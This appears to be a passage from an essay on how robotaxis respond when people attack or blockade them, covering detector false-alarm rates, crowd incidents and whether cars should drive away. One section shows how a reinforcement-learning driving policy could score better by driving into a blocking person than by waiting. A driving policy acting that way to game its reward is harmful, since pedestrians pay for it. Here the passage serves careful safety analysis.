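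The detector's alarms are more likely to be correct where attacks are common. If one encounter in 100 is an attack, as might be the case during a riot, about 91% of alarms are correct. This assumes that the detector's error rate is no higher than usual, which is doubtful when ordinary people are running, shouting and standing in the road. Operators can also withdraw their cars during a riot, as Waymo did in Los Angeles.

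How accurate a detector has to be depends on how the car responds to an alarm. If there are 100 false alarms for each real one, a response is worthwhile only if it does more than 100 times as much good in an attack as it does harm in a false alarm. Alerting a support worker could meet that standard, since a false alarm wastes only a little of the worker's time, but driving at someone almost certainly couldn't.

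Anderson and Shumailov report in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine* that inputs designed to fool a machine-learning system are easier to detect than to block, so a system can become more cautious when it detects one. This is a safer use of detection because a false alarm causes some delay but doesn't put a harmless person in more danger.

### What a blockade could teach a policy

A policy trained by reinforcement learning could learn to push past people even if it had no attack detector. Under the junction reward that Knox and colleagues audited, standing still for six minutes, as Fulop's car did, would lose 18 points, while hitting the man would lose 11. If the policy expected a wait that long and didn't discount later losses, driving into him would score better than waiting.

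Even with LeTS-Drive's heavier collision penalty, a car loses 600 points for a ten-minute delay and about 500 for touching someone at almost zero speed. The audit's scores for a parked car imply that simulated drives ended after about 20 seconds with the junction reward and two minutes with LeTS-Drive's, so neither policy would have been trained on blockades that long. A developer who added long blockades to the training without raising the collision penalty could make the car more dangerous.

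In September 2025, a crowd in San Francisco blocked and climbed on an empty Waymo until police cleared the way. "We're teaching artificial intelligence that people are dangerous," Selika Josiah Talbott, a transport policy expert and former federal adviser, told Wang (2025) in *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*. This could happen, but the incident doesn't show that it is happening. A crowd can change the driving policy only if developers use the recordings for training, and what the policy learns then depends on the reward function and on how often such scenes appear.

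### Whether the car should ever drive away

Besides the risk of false alarms, another argument for stopping whatever happens is that a moving car could injure someone during a real attack. An attacker may be holding on to the car or have a foot in front of a wheel, and bystanders may be close by. After the Cruise collision in San Francisco, a car moved off because its software had lost track of a person, and a scuffle around a car creates many chances to repeat that mistake. Stopping also protects the attacker, whose life matters more than damage to a windscreen, even though they have committed a crime.

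Some passengers prefer a driverless car even in these situations. Five men on e-bikes banged on the windows of Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo for about five minutes while it stood still in Los Angeles. He told Griffith that he had felt safe, partly because the cameras were recording, and that he thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

Fulop's experience is a strong argument against staying put. He believed the man would have broken through if he had kept hitting the same window. Watson's attackers did break the windows, and the firework in Chinatown could have killed a passenger. Nobody reported a serious injury in these cases, but so few cases can't establish that staying put is safe. If a car never moves when someone is nearby, attackers can also expect that the passenger won't be able to drive away.

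SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the car should have tried to get away from Fulop's attacker even at the risk of hitting him or a pedestrian. I don't think it should have, because a car that acted on such judgements would often be wrong. A car can still leave whenever it has a clear path, forwards or backwards, and it can follow that rule whether the person nearby is an attacker or a tourist taking photographs. Remote staff could look for such a path as soon as a passenger calls, instead of waiting for the attacker to lose interest.

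Letting a passenger take over, as the GM patent suggests, is riskier. People often take taxis because they have been drinking, and a frightened passenger might accelerate into the crowd. A button that sounds the horn would be safer, and it would have let Watson call for attention while the car stood still.
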